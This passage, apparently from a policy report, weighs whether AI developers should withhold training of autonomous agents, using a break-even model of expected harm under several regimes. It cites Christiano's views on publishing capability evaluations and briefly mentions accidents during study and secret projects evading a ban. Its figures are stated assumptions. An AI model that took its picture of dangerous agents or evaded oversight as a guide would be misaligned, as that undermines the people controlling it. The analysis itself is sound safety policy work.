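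The formula fails if developers withhold autonomy for ever, because it compares two schedules for reaching the same point, one faster at first and the other faster later. With a permanent halt, nobody reaches that point, so no later days are lost and there is no period of very capable agents in which an extra day would be worth twice as much. Setting c to zero gives a benefit of one day for every day of the halt, which only measures how long the halt lasts. The formula also leaves out how likely people are to keep a promise to withhold autonomy for ever, which is the important question about such a promise.

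Christiano had a much firmer opinion about sharing information. He estimated, as a "wild guess", that the benefits of sharing what is known about AI models' abilities are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up their development. He reasoned that the people pushing hardest for progress already know what the models can do, while governments and the public do not, so information changes how cautious people behave more than how people in a hurry do. He had helped start the evaluation project whose publications he was defending, though he wrote that he had supported it because he already held this view.

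But he did not recommend building agents to improve safety. He was hesitant about deliberately speeding up their development, called it a very inefficient way to reduce risk, and strongly discouraged anyone from trying, since commercial researchers would find the same improvements anyway. He was also thinking of agents built from readable steps, whereas developers have since come to rely on end-to-end training. His essay is a good argument for testing existing agents and publishing the results, but not for training a new generation to learn from it.

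### A break-even model

Abstaining from training autonomy lowers the chance that dangerous agents appear, but leaves people less prepared if they do. This report uses a small model of its own to compare the two effects. The model's numbers are assumptions meant to show how the answer changes, not estimates.

Let p be the chance that dangerous agents appear if frontier developers keep training agents, and q the chance if they withhold agentic training. Let H be the harm that such agents would do if nobody had prepared. Full preparation, with frontier agents to study, removes a share b of that harm. Without frontier agents, a share s of this benefit survives. The expected harm is:

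- **If developers train agents:** p × (1 − b) × H
- **If they withhold:** q × (1 − s × b) × H

Withholding is better when q/p is less than (1 − b)/(1 − s × b), which means it cuts the chance of dangerous agents by a larger factor than the lost preparation raises the harm they cause.

Suppose full preparation cuts the harm from dangerous agents by 40% (b = 0.4), and half of that benefit remains without frontier agents. The harm is then 80% of what it would have been with no preparation, rather than 60%. Withholding is therefore better if the chance of dangerous agents falls below 75% (60/80) of what it was, for example from 20% to below 15%.

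The break-even point varies a great deal with the assumptions:

| Harm left after full preparation | None of the benefit survives | Half survives | Four-fifths survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 56% |

Each figure in the last three columns is the level below which the chance must fall, as a percentage of its original value. Someone who thinks preparation achieves little, as Nate Soares does, should accept withholding even if it reduces the chance only slightly, while someone who thinks preparation could prevent most of the harm should demand a large reduction. Part of the dispute about withholding may therefore be about whether preparation works. Christiano believed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI abilities could cut risk by tens of percent, which would fit the first two rows better than the third.

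Accidents during study, such as the break-ins of 2026, count against training. If A is the expected harm from accidents, as a fraction of p × H, the break-even point becomes (1 − b + A)/(1 − s × b). In the main example, an A of 0.05 raises it from 75% to 81%. An A of 0.2 raises it to 100%, so withholding would be as good as training even if it did nothing to reduce the chance of dangerous agents. The known damage in 2026 was tiny compared with the feared catastrophes, which suggests that A has been close to zero so far, but it could be much larger for stronger agents. An accident that is itself the catastrophe should count towards p, not A, so that it isn't counted twice.

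The model also treats s and q as separate, when in practice both depend on how easy it is to turn a reasoning model into an agent. Suppose the conversion is easy, so 90% of the benefit survives and the chance falls only to 95% of what it was. With b at 0.4, expected harm is then 61% of p × H under withholding, almost the same as the 60% under training. Now suppose the conversion is hard, so only 30% of the benefit survives but the chance falls by half. Expected harm under withholding is then 44%, and withholding is clearly better. With b at 0.8, however, training is better in both cases. Expected harm is 20% under training, compared with 27% under withholding if the conversion is easy and 38% if it is hard.

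The model leaves out everything useful that agents do apart from helping people prepare, so it understates what people lose by withholding. It also leaves out time, which biases it the other way. A halt that only postpones dangerous agents by a year leaves q close to p, but people can use the year to repair software and pass laws. If that made them as prepared as they would have been with frontier agents, s would be 1, and any reduction in the chance would make withholding better.

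### Which number matters most

If only one developer abstains, the chance of dangerous agents and the benefit of preparation both fall slightly. Suppose the chance falls to 98% of what it was, because competitors carry on, and 95% of the benefit survives, because researchers can study the competitors' agents. With b at 0.4, expected harm is 60.8% of p × H, compared with 60% if the developer had carried on. The inputs are too uncertain for that difference to be meaningful. The result depends on whether other developers follow. If enough of them did to bring the chance down to 90% of what it was, expected harm would fall to 56% of p × H. If abstaining only moved customers to a more reckless company, the chance might not fall at all.

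If all frontier developers abstain, the most important number is the chance that followers build dangerous agents anyway. Suppose half the benefit of preparation survives. If followers keep nearly their present pace and that chance falls only to 90%, expected harm rises from 60% to 72%. If they depended heavily on copying and the chance falls to 60%, expected harm drops to 48%. Current evidence does not settle which case is closer to the truth, because the lags of three to ten months come from a period when followers had leaders to copy. The second most important number is s, the share of the benefit that survives, which developers can influence. If developers let evaluators retrain their models freely and four-fifths of the benefit survived, expected harm with the chance at 90% would be 61%, almost the same as if they had trained agents.

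Under a worldwide ban, the quality of verification matters most. If the ban cuts the chance of a dangerous agent to a fifth of what it was and 30% of the benefit of preparation survives, expected harm is about 18%. Training agents could lower expected harm further only if full preparation removed more than 85% of the harm. But if a secret project could evade the inspectors and the chance fell only to 80% of what it was, expected harm would be 70%, worse than with no ban. Governments could reduce this danger by letting a monitored laboratory build small agents for testing. That would preserve more of the benefit of preparation, but it would slightly raise the chance that a dangerous agent came from the laboratory itself.
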